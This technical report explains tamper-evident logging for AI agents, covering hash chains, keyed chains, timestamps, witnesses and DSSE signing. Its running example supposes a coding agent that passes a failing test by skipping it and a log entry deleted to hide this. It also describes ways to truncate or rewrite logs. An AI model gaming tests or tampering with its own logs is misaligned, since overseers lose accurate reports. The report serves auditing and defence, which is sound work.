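# Tamper-evident logging for AI systems: transparency logs, signed attestations and supply-chain provenance

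## What tamper-evident logging is and what it assumes

Tamper-evident logging is a way of keeping records so that someone who does not trust the record keeper can detect later changes to them. Researchers first developed its cryptographic methods for dated documents and computer audit logs. Engineers have since applied them to records of how software was made, and now to the logs of AI agents, which are language models that can read files, run commands and send requests through a surrounding program. The methods do not prevent anyone from altering a log. They also do not ensure that the log was accurate and complete in the first place, which is much of the difficulty in practice.

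Suppose a company uses a coding agent to fix a bug. The program around the model, called the harness, passes text to the model, runs the commands it generates, and writes a log entry for each step.

| Entry | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Read the issue that describes the bug |
| 1 | Read a source file |
| 2 | Made an edit |
| 3 | Ran a test, which failed |
| 4 | Made another edit |
| 5 | Ran a test, which passed |
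| 6 | Committed the change |
| 7 | Pushed the commit to the shared repository |

Some weeks later the change causes trouble, and somebody wants entry 3 gone. Entry 3 records a failed test, so anyone reading the log might ask whether the edit at step 4 fixed the code or loosened the test. Without entry 3, the log shows that the agent made two edits, ran the test once and passed.

If the log is an ordinary text file, anyone who can write to the file can remove the entry. That includes an administrator at the company, an intruder with an administrator's rights, and the agent itself if its commands can reach the log's directory. To hide the gap, they need only renumber the later entries. The deletion can't be detected from the repository, which received only the finished commit and no record of the earlier failed test. A colleague with an earlier copy of the log would notice, and the company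 that serves the model might too, if it kept its own list of calls. Without an independent record, meaning one kept by a party the log's writer does not control, the deletion would probably go unnoticed.

Investigators ran into this problem after an intruder broke into DigiNotar in the summer of 2011. DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company whose signatures browsers accepted as proof that a website was genuine. *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report by the security firm Fox-IT, describes how the intruder compromised all eight servers that managed certificates. DigiNotar generally kept its logs on those same servers, and the investigators found signs of tampering in the logs. They could still make some inconclusive observations from suspicious entries, but they could conclude nothing from the absence of such entries. Fox-IT identified 531 rogue certificates, warned that the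 list was not exhaustive, and concluded that no certificate from the affected authorities could be relied on any longer, including the legitimate ones.

### Hashes, codes, signatures and timestamps

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) requires that such a function h be easy to compute and that it be infeasible to find two different inputs x and x′ with h(x) = h(x′). If an auditor notes the hash of the eight-entry log on Monday, and the log she receives on Friday has the same hash, then for all practical purposes the two logs are identical. The hash doesn't show who wrote the log or when. It must also be kept where someone editing the log can't change it, because the function is public and anyone who deletes entry 3 can compute a new hash to replace the old one.

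A message authentication code adds a secret key. As Route Fifty's *New version of FIPS hashing standard approved* (2008) explains, the sender and recipient share the key, the sender uses it to compute a digest of the message, and the recipient repeats the computation. A match shows that nobody has altered the message and that it came from the other holder of the key. An intruder without the key therefore cannot drop entry 3 and supply a valid code for what remains. But anyone who can check the code can also forge it. If the company and its auditor share the key and later produce different logs, an outsider cannot tell from the codes which one rewrote its log.

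Digital signatures remove the need for a shared secret. The signer has a pair of keys. According to NIST's *Guideline for Using Crypto Standards in the Fed. Gov't*, the private key computes the signature, the public key verifies it, and nobody can efficiently work out the private key from the public one. Anyone can therefore check a signature without being able to make one. A valid signature shows that a person or program with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes. The signer could be someone who stole the key, or the rightful owner signing again after a change of mind. If the company controls the key the harness signs with, it can drop entry 3, sign the other seven, and present a log with a valid signature.

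A trusted timestamp comes from an outside timestamping authority, which signs a hash together with the time. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) defines the standard protocol and mentions log entries as one use. The authority receives only a hash, and the protocol forbids it to examine that hash beyond checking its type and length, so it vouches only that the data existed before the stated time. If the company has the eight-entry log stamped when the run ends and gives the stamp to an auditor, a seven-entry version made a week later will not match. But if the company deletes entry 3 before requesting the stamp, it gets a valid stamp on seven entries. It could also have both versions stamped within the same minute and keep whichever it later prefers.

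Haber and Stornetta noted that if time may pass between creating a document and stamping it, the stamp is evidence only against back-dating. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) observed that showing a document is no older than a given moment requires it to report events that nobody could have predicted before then. An auditor who suspects that a company prepared its log in advance could have the harness copy a random number she has just chosen into entry 0.

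A signature does not prevent a timestamping service from signing a false time, so Haber and Stornetta proposed constraining the service by linking its certificates. Each certificate contains the client's hash, the time, and data from the certificate issued just before it, and the service tells each client who came next. A challenger can then ask that next client for their certificate and check it for the disputed hash. To back-date a document, the service would have to alter certificates that other people already hold. According to Haber and Stornetta, the only fraud still possible was to fabricate a chain of certificates long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* later showed that a single user colluding with the service could still back-date a timestamp under their scheme, even though the hashes and signatures were sound.

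### Integrity, completeness and truth

A log has integrity if its entries are the ones originally written, in the original order. It is complete if the recorder, the component that writes the entries, wrote one for every event it was supposed to record. An entry is true if what it reports happened. Each of these properties can fail while the others hold.

If the harness writes all eight entries faithfully and an administrator deletes entry 3 the next day, the log loses its integrity, although it was complete and true when written. If a setting makes the harness discard the results of failed commands, it writes only seven entries. The log is then incomplete, even though all seven are accurate and nobody alters them afterwards. If a bug makes the harness misread the test result at step 3 and record the test as passed, entry 3 is false, even though no entry is missing and nobody has changed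 the log.

Hashes, codes, signatures and timestamps address the administrator's deletion, but every check succeeds on the seven entries from the discarding harness and on the eight that include the false pass. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, distinguish the insider who tampers with recorded history from the one who performs "unlogged activities", and they concede that a malicious client could insert garbage. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, state that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker has taken over the machine, because from then on it will record whatever the attacker wants.

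Integrity is still useful because anyone who wants a false log has to falsify it at the time of writing, before knowing which entries will matter. When the test failed at step 3, nobody at the company had a reason to hide it. They had a reason weeks later, but by then they couldn't have changed the entry in a log with integrity without detection.

### Detection is not prevention

Cryptography cannot produce a tamper-proof log, one that nobody could alter. Schneier and Kelsey point out that preventing deletion takes hardware that cannot overwrite data, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout, and they recall that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Their own method guarantees only that deletion will be detected, provided the machine eventually communicates with a trusted one.

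Detection does not recover the entry, either. When the trusted machine in their scheme finds a gap, the other machine may have done something improper that escaped audit, or something proper whose record is lost. Similarly, the auditor of the coding agent would know that someone had removed part of the log, but she would need a surviving copy to learn that the missing part was a failed test. Crosby and Wallach likewise rely on replication to preserve the data, and they treat it as a separate problem.

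Companies often offer write-once storage as the solution. It protects well against accidents and ordinary intruders, but much less well against the company that owns it. In the slides for their talk, Crosby and Wallach object that the security of such appliances depends on their correct operation. Many products enforce the write-once rule in software on ordinary disks, and an insider with full privileges and physical access can bypass it. Even if a disk truly cannot be overwritten, its owner can write seven entries to a fresh disk and discard the old one. If the auditor had received a hash of the original log at the time, the log on the fresh disk would not match it. The two measures work well together because write-once storage helps preserve the data and the hash exposes a substitution.

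Tamper-evident logging assumes that someone audits the log. Under Crosby and Wallach's definition, a log is not tamper-evident if its keeper knows that nobody will audit an entry, because tampering with that entry will go undiscovered. Whether a log is tamper-evident therefore depends partly on what its auditors do.

### The parties, and whom each mechanism trusts

This report refers to six parties. The agent acts, and the harness runs it and usually writes the log. The operator is the organisation that runs both and usually stores the log. A log operator, which may be a separate organisation, runs a transparency log, an append-only log whose behaviour outsiders can check using short proofs computed from a tree of hashes. An independent witness countersigns the transparency log's current state after checking that it extends the last state the witness saw. The auditor examines the evidence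 and decides what to believe.

| Mechanism | Whom the auditor must trust | What misplaced trust allows |
|---|---|---|
| Hash that the auditor received during the run | Nobody further, as to later changes | Nothing, if she kept the hash safe |
| Message authentication code | Every holder of the shared key | A key holder drops entry 3 and recomputes the code |
| Signature made by the harness | Whoever controls the private key, usually the operator | The operator drops entry 3 and signs again |
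| Trusted timestamp | The timestamping authority | The authority back-dates a log that lacks entry 3 |
| Transparency log without witnesses | The log operator, unless auditors compare what it shows them | The log operator shows one history with entry 3 and another without it |
| Transparency log with witnesses | Enough witnesses not to collude with the log operator | Colluding witnesses countersign both histories |

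Every row also assumes that the harness recorded step 3 as a failure. The agent is not in the middle column, which is correct only if its commands cannot reach the harness's files or keys. If they can, the agent is in effect one of the log's writers.

The other scheme that Haber and Stornetta proposed in 1991 used an early form of witness. The document's hash seeds a pseudorandom generator that selects k clients, each of whom must sign the time. If a fraction ε of all clients is dishonest, a forger needs on average ε⁻ᵏ attempts before the selection contains only accomplices. With a tenth of the clients dishonest and twelve signatures required, that is a trillion attempts. The witnesses of a transparency log are usually a short list of named organisations, so this calculation does not apply, and an auditor has to judge whether those organisations would collude.

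Older designs made different trust assumptions. Schneier and Kelsey assume a machine that behaves well until it is compromised, and they protect what it wrote before then. Crosby and Wallach distrust the keeper of the log from the start. They trust clients only while the clients are following the procedure for inserting an event, and they need at least one incorruptible auditor. The later model suits a coding agent better, since the party with a motive to remove entry 3 may be the operator, who was in control throughout. The client here is the harness, which also belongs to the operator, so the entry should reach outsiders quickly, before anyone has a reason to withhold it. Crosby and Wallach require clients to pass the log's signed commitments on to auditors immediately. Schneier and Kelsey say that if one expects a compromise every minute, the machine should send its entries away at least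 once or twice a minute.

### From notebooks to agents

Haber and Stornetta took their model from the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages are hard to remove without leaving a mark. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) addressed log files on a machine that an attacker may capture. Its method links the entries and replaces the secret key after each one. Checking a long chain of entries is slow, however, and in 2009 Crosby and Wallach presented a log built as a tree. By their figures, proving that one event belongs to a log of 80 million events might take an 800 MB trace with a classic chain, but took 3 KB with the tree.

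The DigiNotar break-in led to the first very large use of tamper-evident logging. In 2011, Google engineers began work on Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that website owners can search for certificates they never requested. Nordberg (2014), in *Auditable logs?*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, said that its hash trees were the ones in Crosby and Wallach's paper. Software distributors then adopted similar logs for package signatures and records of how packages were built. Developers are now applying the technique to AI agents, where a single company commonly runs the agent, owns the harness and stores the log.

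## Writing the local log: which events to record and how to chain them

A recorder can log only the events that pass through it, so its position limits which disputes the log can later settle. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for software that checks an agent's actions before they run, compares several positions by what they capture and how easily an agent could bypass them.

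### Where the recorder sits

A library inside the agent's code captures the most, because it has access to the user's request, the conversation and the agent's memory as well as the tool calls. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes one such library, a Python package by Brian Kuan. A developer adds it with one line of code, and it appends a line to a file for every tool call, model call, data access and approval. Errico objects that such a library's coverage depends on how thoroughly the developer integrates it. A call that takes an unwrapped path leaves no entry, and neither does a call to a tool that somebody adds later and forgets to wrap.

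A recorder inside the harness, where tool calls execute, captures every call with its arguments and result, but not what a command does after it starts. If the agent runs `make test` and that command calls a script that rewrites a file, the log records the command but not the change to the file. The recorder is also subject to the harness's bugs and has the same owner. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a preprint in which a harness's own hash chain flagged none of 28 injected omissions and fabrications, while a log outside the harness flagged all 28.

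A proxy between the harness and the tools, which Errico calls a protocol gateway, is harder to bypass, provided the network leaves the agent no other route. The agent connects to the gateway instead of the tool servers, typically through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools. The gateway records each structured request and reply, but it misses shell commands, local file access and direct web or database connections, which make up most of what a coding agent does.

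The operating system is the hardest recorder to evade. On Linux, eBPF runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel that can record system calls, the requests any program makes to open a file, start a process or connect to a network. But these records reveal little about what a program is trying to do. They can show that it wrote to a socket, but not that it was emailing a customer list, and they can't show the contents of encrypted traffic.

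The service that receives an action can also keep a record. The operator might not control this record, which is a major advantage, but it covers only the requests that arrive.

| Recorder | Steps of the example it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Library in the agent's code | All eight, if the developer wrapped every tool | Calls by unwrapped paths |
| Harness | All eight, as commands | What each command did once it was running |
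| Proxy | Reading the issue (0) and perhaps the push (7) | The file reads, edits, tests and commit (1 to 6) |
| Operating system | Traces of all eight | What the traces meant; encrypted contents |
| Repository host | Reading the issue (0) and the push (7) | Everything local (1 to 6) |

Only recorders on the operator's own machine capture step 3, the failing test, but two such recorders are still better than one. Errico recommends a library or gateway to capture meaning, backed by a kernel recorder for coverage. In the example, if the harness's log lists one test run and the kernel's log shows two test processes starting, someone has to explain the difference. An administrator with full control of the machine could still edit both logs.

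Companies that rent a hosted agent, such as ChatGPT, control neither its code nor the servers it runs on. Errico wants vendors to offer these companies a hook that runs before every tool call, but concedes that they must then trust the vendor to run it every time.

If the harness keeps running while the recorder is down, the log will have a gap that looks as if the agent was idle. Errico's gateway fails closed, so tool calls fail until the gateway is back up. This makes the tools somewhat less available, but a recorder crash alone doesn't let the agent act unrecorded through that route.

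### What an entry needs to hold

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes eight groups of fields for each event, and Errico's specification requires a similar list. Seven of the eight groups apply to a single agent. For entry 3, they might look like this:

| Field | Entry 3 |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Run `pytest tests/test_parser.py` |
| Policy decision | Allowed, under version 14 of the rules |
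| Approval | None required |
| Executed action | `pytest tests/test_parser.py`, in the project directory |
| Result | Exit code 1; 11 tests passed, 1 failed |
| Context | Hashes of the files the agent had read; development environment |
| Software | Versions or hashes of the harness, the tools and the loaded packages |

The eighth group covers delegation, recording which other agent asked for the action and with what authority. Errico adds the identities behind the action (the person who set the task, the service account, the agent instance and the session) and the permissions each had at the time.

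Many logs record the tool's name and the outcome but not the arguments. Suppose the example's log does this, so entry 3 shows only that the agent ran the tests and they failed, and entry 5 that it ran the tests and they passed. A customer claims the agent hid the failure, and the company replies that the edit at step 4 fixed the bug. Both accounts fit the log. Now suppose the entries include the arguments, and the command at step 5 was `pytest tests/test_parser.py -k "not empty_input"`. The extra option tells the test program to skip any test with "empty_input" in its name. If that was the test that failed at step 3, the customer is right about how the agent got the pass, because the second run skipped that test.

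Recording the commands alone may not be enough. Even if the two test commands are identical, the agent could have changed the test file at step 4, or a configuration file that excludes certain tests. So the entry for the edit needs the file's path and the change itself, and the entries for the two test runs should include hashes of the files they used.

The log should record both the proposed action and the executed action because they can differ. Errico's specification lets a policy engine change an action's parameters before it runs, and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists a mismatch between the approved and the executed action among the threats an audit must address, along with falsified tool-call records. For the same reason, the approval field should identify the specific action, since "approved: yes" would fit any action. Bindschaedler and colleagues want the field to hold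 the text the approver saw and a signature tying the approver to that action.

The model's reasoning is deliberately left out of the log. Its form varies between providers and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual-property problems, and some providers' contracts forbid logging it. An investigator might still want it, for example to learn whether the agent meant to skip a failing test. But the reasoning is only more text from the model, while the logged command records what the agent ran.

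### Writing the entry before the action

The recorder should write the action and the policy decision to the log, and confirm that they are there, before it lets the action run. Otherwise the actions that matter most may leave no trace, because a command that deletes the log directory, kills the harness or gives an intruder control of the machine does so before the recorder can write an entry. The recorder then writes the result in a second entry that refers to the first. If an action crashes the machine, its entry has no result, so an auditor knows where to look. The example uses one entry per step to stay readable.

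This order is also necessary under Errico's specification, which requires the system to be able to block an action before it has any effect. The specification also requires a record of each refusal. An investigator would want to know that an agent tried to read a password file, even if the attempt failed.

The same timing problem exists inside the operating system, on a much shorter scale. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) explain that many loggers put system calls in a queue and process them later. An attacker who has just used system calls to gain full privileges can change the queued entries that record the attack. Earlier researchers had demonstrated this race in practice. Nitro, the logging system Zhao and colleagues built, computes each entry's cryptographic tag while handling the system call. The entry can then wait in memory, because any later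 change to it will be detectable.

Agents often run several tools at once, but a chain needs its entries in a single order. Bindschaedler and colleagues send all entries through one writer, which numbers them, and mark the entries for actions that ran concurrently. Without that mark, an auditor could conclude that one action led to another when its result only arrived first.

### Turning an entry into bytes

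A hash function works on bytes, and the same log entry can be written as different bytes. In JSON, the text format most agent logs use, `{"exit":1,"tool":"test"}` and `{"tool":"test","exit":1}` mean the same thing but have unrelated hashes. Different libraries may also print a number as 1 or as 1.0, or add a space after a colon. An auditor who loads the log with one library and rehashes it with another will then find mismatches even if nobody altered the log. This also lets an operator who did alter the log blame the library for the mismatches.

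The recorder and the auditor need deterministic serialisation, a rule that gives each entry exactly one encoding. For JSON, the RFC 8785 standard does this by sorting the keys, fixing how numbers appear and removing optional spaces. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) uses it for signed records of human decisions about halted agents. Bindschaedler and colleagues prefer the deterministic form of CBOR, a compact binary format, because they see JSON's ambiguities about numbers and key order as a constant risk. A recorder could instead keep the exact bytes it hashed, but this fails if a database parses the entries and writes them back with different formatting.

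### Keeping payloads apart from their hashes

Recording exact arguments makes a log more useful but also riskier, because commands can contain passwords and test data can contain customers' names. Erasing personal data at a customer's request would also break the chain. Designers usually address these problems by splitting each entry in two. Bindschaedler and colleagues keep a small record with the event's number, time, tool name and the hash of its payload, and store the payload (the full arguments and results) separately and encrypted. The chain covers only the small records, so an auditor can check all of it without reading any payloads. If she receives a payload, she can verify it by hashing it and comparing the result with the hash in the record.

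To let her read some payloads and not others, they encrypt each one under its own key. A master secret yields a key for each batch of events, and the batch key yields a key for each event:

K_batch = HKDF(master secret, batch number)

k_event = HKDF(K_batch, event number)

HKDF is a standard key-derivation function. Someone who holds one derived key can't use it to compute the original secret or the other keys derived from that secret. If the auditor is investigating three events out of a thousand, the company gives her only the keys for those three. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a court that obtains the batch key can read the entire batch. The scheme suits cooperative audits, where the company chooses what to disclose.

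To delete logged data, the company destroys the payload and keeps the record. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation service, running outside the agent's host, that clears the encrypted payloads of rows past their retention date, keeps the rows, and appends an entry to record the deletion. The chain still verifies because its hashes cover digests of the contents rather than the encrypted data. To make copies in backups unreadable, the company has to destroy the key, but under the two-level scheme above it could derive the same key again from the master secret. To erase single events this way, it needs an independent random key for each one.

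The remaining hash can reveal the deleted data. Suppose the recorder hashes the exit code of the test at step 3 as a payload on its own. Anyone can compute the hashes of 0 and 1 and see which matches. A ten-digit phone number has ten billion possible values, but a single modern graphics card computes billions of SHA-256 hashes a second, so anyone with the plain hash can recover a deleted number in seconds. *aiAuthZ* calls redacted payloads unrecoverable, but for guessable contents that is true only if each hash also covers something an outsider can't guess.

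The usual remedy is a salt, a long random value r that the recorder draws afresh for each payload. The record then holds

c = H(r ‖ payload),

where ‖ means joining the two strings of bytes. The recorder stores r with the payload under the same encryption and destroys them together. Without r, a guess at the phone number can't be checked. The salt gives the operator no freedom to change the payload later, because it would have to find a second pair of salt and payload with the same hash, and a sound hash function makes that infeasible.

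The split creates a new way to lose evidence. The company can discard the payload of entry 3, keep its hash, and present an intact chain that shows a test ran but not its result. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee access to the payloads and that the parties need a separate arrangement for it. In the coding example, the recorder could put the exit code in the open record, where it reveals nothing personal. It could also send a copy of each encrypted payload to a second organisation.

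### Chaining the eight entries

With the entries in a fixed encoding, the chain itself is short work. *aiAuthZ* gives a typical construction. Each row stores its number i, a copy pᵢ of the previous row's hash, the entry eᵢ, and its own hash

hᵢ = SHA-256(pᵢ ‖ i ‖ eᵢ), where pᵢ = hᵢ₋₁.

Row 0 has no predecessor, so p₀ is an agreed starting value, such as a string of zeros. If pᵢ and i always have the same length, there is only one way to read the joined string. For the example, the recorder computes

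h₀ = SHA-256(p₀ ‖ 0 ‖ "read the issue")

h₁ = SHA-256(h₀ ‖ 1 ‖ "read a source file")

and so on to h₇, the head of the chain, which depends on every entry before it.

To verify the log, a program checks that each row's number is one more than the last, that pᵢ equals the hash stored in the row before, and that hashing the row's contents gives hᵢ. The *aiAuthZ* verifier reports which check failed, and the failed check is a clue to what happened.

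Suppose an administrator edits entry 3 so that the test appears to have passed. The contents of row 3 no longer produce h₃, so verification fails there. If he recomputes h₃, row 4 still contains the old value in p₄, so verification fails at the link between rows 3 and 4. If he then corrects p₄, the contents of row 4 no longer produce h₄. The same problem recurs in each later row, and verification passes only when he has recomputed everything up to h₇.

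If someone deletes row 3, the row numbers jump from 2 to 4. If they then renumber the later rows, those rows no longer match their stored hashes, because each hash covers the row number. The row after the gap also still points to the deleted row's hash.

Reordering can be subtler. Swapping entries 3 and 4 would produce a log with two edits in a row, then a failed test, then a passed test with no change in between. A reader would conclude that the test was unreliable and the failure meant nothing. If he moves whole rows, the numbers run 2, 4, 3, 5 and the sequence check fails. If he leaves the numbers and hashes in place and swaps only the contents, neither row matches its hash.

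### Truncation and rewriting

The verification program compares only the rows it is given, so if the administrator removes rows 3 to 7, rows 0 to 2 still pass every check. Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), whose *BioFirewall* system screens plans for genome editing and keeps a chained log of its decisions, note that every prefix of a valid chain is also a valid chain, so nothing inside a truncated log distinguishes it from one that was always short.

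In the example, the shortened log would end at the first edit, while the repository shows a commit and a push. The company could say the recorder had crashed, which can happen without any bad intent. Kuan told Help Net Security that, according to Hugging Face's account of the agent-run intrusion it suffered in July 2026, investigators could retrieve only some of the agent's logs.

An administrator can avoid detection by rewriting the full chain. They delete entry 3, renumber the later entries, and run the recorder's hashing code over the seven that remain. This requires no secret and takes well under a millisecond. The result is a valid chain that describes a different run. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues say that one administrator controls both the log and the verifier in their release, so the chain detects accidental corruption and tampering by unprivileged users but not a rewrite by someone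 with that control.

Neither attack changes records the administrator can't reach. If an auditor has noted "eight entries, head h₇", a three-entry log is too short, and the rewritten log has a different head. She needs the count as well as the head because the log may have grown to 500 entries by the time she looks, and she uses the count to find row 7, the one to compare with her note. In Kuan's design, an outside party stores the same two values at intervals, and he intends to fund his work by offering that service.

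Entries written after the last note are unprotected until the next one, so the interval between notes matters. If the company sends a note once a day, it has until the end of the day to drop entry 3. A daily note would probably have been enough for the failing test, since nobody wanted it removed until weeks later, but a day is far too long when an agent has just deleted a production database.

### Keyed chains

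A secret key stops anyone who doesn't hold it from recomputing the chain. The hash becomes a message authentication code, and each row's code covers the one before it. In the log that Fernandez built, it is

tᵢ = HMAC-SHA256(K, i ‖ eᵢ ‖ tᵢ₋₁),

where HMAC is a standard way to make such a code from a hash function.

Fernandez tested this log with five kinds of tampering. He changed a field in a middle entry, deleted a middle entry, swapped the first two entries, replaced a code with random characters, and forged the code of entry 0 and copied it into the back-reference of entry 1. Each test ran 100 times on a log of ten entries, and the verifier detected all 500 attempts.

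The result is correct, but it is weaker evidence for the key than it seems. A plain hash chain would also have caught all five simulated attacks, since none of the attackers recomputed the rest of the chain. The key prevents a full rewrite by someone who doesn't have it, so a test of that attack would have been more informative. The tests also left out two attacks that the key doesn't stop. Fernandez assumes the attacker doesn't know K, but someone who does can rewrite the log at will. An attacker can also cut entries off the end without being detected by the key, because the codes on the remaining rows are still genuine. Repeating the tests 100 times adds little, because the check always gives the same result for the same kind of change.

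The log's security therefore depends heavily on where K is kept. By default, BioFirewall keeps the key that signs its approvals in the same process as the screening program. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues say that a signature made this way shows only that nobody without access to the process altered the approval, and that a real deployment needs a separate signing service with the key in protected hardware or a managed store. The same applies to a harness, because the agent's shell commands may be able to read its memory and configuration.

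### Replacing the key after every entry

Schneier and Kelsey's method from the 1990s limits what a stolen key is worth. The recorder uses each key for one entry, derives the next key from it with a one-way function F, and erases the old one:

Kᵢ₊₁ = F(Kᵢ), then erase Kᵢ.

The auditor, or another trusted machine, keeps the starting key K₀ and can derive all the others. Suppose an intruder takes over the logging machine just after the recorder has written entry 5. He finds K₆ in memory and can compute every later key from it, so he can forge entries from 6 onwards. To alter entry 3 he would need K₃, which he can't compute from K₆ because F can't be run backwards. Cryptographers call this protection of entries written before a compromise forward integrity.

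He can still cut the log back to entry 2, but he can't continue it from there because the next entry would need K₃. Someone will notice the cut only if they expect more entries. This is one reason Schneier and Kelsey's guarantee depends on the machine eventually reporting to a trusted one.

Zhao and colleagues deal with truncation by keeping a running tag over the whole log. Nitro starts with a tag T of zeros and, for each entry M, computes

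T ← T ⊕ G(K, M),

where G is an authentication code, K is the key for that entry alone, and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit so that applying the same string twice cancels it. To make the tag fit a log that stops at entry 2, the intruder would have to cancel the contributions of the later entries. Each of those depends on a key that the system has already overwritten.

An earlier system, KennyLoggings, stored its tags unencrypted beside the log, which made truncation easy again. An intruder could delete the recent entries, find the old tag that matched the remaining ones, and restore it as the current tag. Zhao and colleagues show that this attack always succeeds under their definition of security. Nitro also saves some intermediate tags, to help an auditor find where a log was damaged, but it encrypts them first. From a secret state S it derives three values, F(S, 0), F(S, 1) and F(S, 2),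 which become the next state, the next key and a mask for the saved tag. It then overwrites S, which is needed to remove the mask. If the final tag doesn't match, the auditor looks for the last saved tag that does and can rely on the entries up to that point. QuickLog2, the fastest previous system of this kind, keeps one tag for a whole batch, so it can show only that something in the batch is wrong.

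All this rests on two assumptions that an AI company could easily break. Zhao and colleagues assume that nobody can recover a value once the system has overwritten it. But agents often run in virtual machines, and a snapshot of the machine's memory from the start of the run contains the starting key. Zhao and colleagues also have the auditor choose the starting secrets and place them in the machine, but a company that controls the machine at that moment can copy them. The company in the example has no motive to make a copy before the test fails, and if it didn't make one, weeks later it is in the same position as the intruder. The auditor cannot tell from the log whether the company made a copy.

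### What it costs

Hash chaining adds negligible computing overhead to a log of agent actions. *AuditWeave* (2026), a recorder for AI-assisted workflows, took 22.42 microseconds per event with hash chaining, against 0.24 for appending to an ordinary list in memory. That is 93 times as long but still allows about 44,600 events a second on one processor core. The eight entries in the example would take about 0.18 milliseconds, while a single call to the model takes at least tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured similar overhead for their fuller design, about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event.

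System calls are far more frequent, and the overhead of logging them has been a serious obstacle. Zhao and colleagues compared several loggers on a virtual machine with 36 logical cores, using seven stress-test programs. QuickLog2 increased processor time by between 15.9% and 895.1%. Nitro's overhead was 10 to 25 times lower on the stress tests and 2 to 10 times lower on more ordinary workloads such as web browsing. Much of the gain came from giving each core its own key and tag, so that cores don't wait for one another, and from shrinking the entries. In one benchmark, a Nitro entry averaged 24 bytes, compared with 850 for the standard Linux audit program.

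Losing entries under load is a more serious problem than the delay. With 16 threads running, QuickLog2 dropped more than 90% of the log data in six of the seven tests and 31% in the other. When Zhao and colleagues added Nitro's cryptography to eAudit, a fast logger without tamper evidence, the combination lost between 10% and 52%. Nitro lost at most 2.2%. These loads are deliberately extreme, and a coding agent reading files and running a few tests would seldom come near them. But an agent that can run commands can also create load, and if the logger drops an entry before computing its tag, the remaining log still passes verification.

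## Signing the record with DSSE and in-toto

The head of a hash chain, h₇ in the example, fixes all eight entries, but anyone who has the entries can compute it. If the harness signs h₇ with the company's private key when the run ends and sends the signed message to an auditor, the company can't later present a different log without contradicting its own signature or claiming that somebody stole the key. Signature algorithms are mature, but mistakes tend to come before and after signing, when one program selects the bytes to sign and another interprets them.

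### How a valid signature can mislead

Signatures cover bytes, but the programs that make and check them mostly handle parsed JSON. To agree on the bytes, the signer and the verifier can each convert the JSON to the canonical form that recorders use for hashing, which RFC 8785, the IETF's *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, defines. (The IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, publishes many of the internet's technical specifications.)

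The signer and verifier must convert the record to identical bytes. Nora Foundation's programming lesson *Canonicalization (RFC 8785 JCS)* lists four recurring bugs, which involve key sorting, the formatting of some numbers, broken Unicode characters, and values such as negative zero. RFC 8785 sorts keys by their UTF-16 codes, which puts an emoji before a full-width Latin letter. A library that sorts by UTF-8 codes reverses that order, which can make a valid signature on an unchanged record fail verification.

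A verifier can also accept a dishonest document, which is worse. Suppose the harness signed the canonical form of `{"exit":1}`, and an attacker sends the auditor `{"exit":0,"exit":1}`. Many parsers keep only the last of two fields with the same name, so her verifier finds exit code 1, rebuilds the canonical form and accepts the signature. If she then opens the same text in a viewer that keeps the first field, she sees exit code 0, which would mean the test passed. RFC 8785 excludes duplicate names, but some verifiers don't enforce that rule.

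Signing several kinds of message with one key creates another risk. Suppose the company's test server signs `{"id":41,"ok":true}` to report that test run 41 passed, but in the deployment system the same message means that a manager approved release 41. If the signature covers only those bytes, anyone who has the signed test result can submit it as an approval.

An older standard for signing XML documents ran into similar trouble. In the IETF mailing-list discussion *Plain text JSON digital signatures*, one contributor argued that the trouble came less from canonicalisation than from confusion over which part of a document the signature covered and what a signature on that part meant.

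### The DSSE envelope

DSSE, the Dead Simple Signing Envelope, avoids canonical forms by signing the payload's exact bytes, and it signs the payload's type along with them. *DSSE Protocol* (2024) defines the signature as

signature = Sign(PAE(type, body)),

where PAE, the pre-authentication encoding, joins the two parts into one string:

PAE(type, body) = "DSSEv1" + space + length of type + space + type + space + length of body + space + body

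The lengths count bytes and appear as ordinary decimal digits. For a ten-byte payload holding the result of step 3, the harness signs these 59 bytes:

| Part | Text | Bytes in hexadecimal |
|---|---|---|
| Version, space | `DSSEv1` | 44 53 53 45 76 31 20 |
| Length of type, space | `35` | 33 35 20 |
| Type, space | `application/vnd.example.result+json` | 61 70 70 6c 69 63 61 74 69 6f 6e 2f 76 6e 64 2e 65 78 61 6d 70 6c 65 2e 72 65 73 75 6c 74 2b 6a 73 6f 6e 20 |
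| Length of body, space | `10` | 31 30 20 |
| Body | `{"exit":1}` | 7b 22 65 78 69 74 22 3a 31 7d |

The lengths prevent anyone from moving the boundary between type and body. Without them, type `a` with body `b c` and type `a b` with body `c` would both produce `a b c`. Adding the lengths changes the results to `1 a 3 b c` and `3 a b 1 c`, respectively.

The type should name the specific kind of message. The test result and the approval are both JSON, so the generic `application/json` would leave them interchangeable.

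To transmit the result, *DSSE Envelope* (2024) recommends a small JSON object:

```
{
  "payload": "eyJleGl0IjoxfQ==",
  "payloadType": "application/vnd.example.result+json",
  "signatures": [{"keyid": "harness-2026", "sig": "<signature>"}]
}
```

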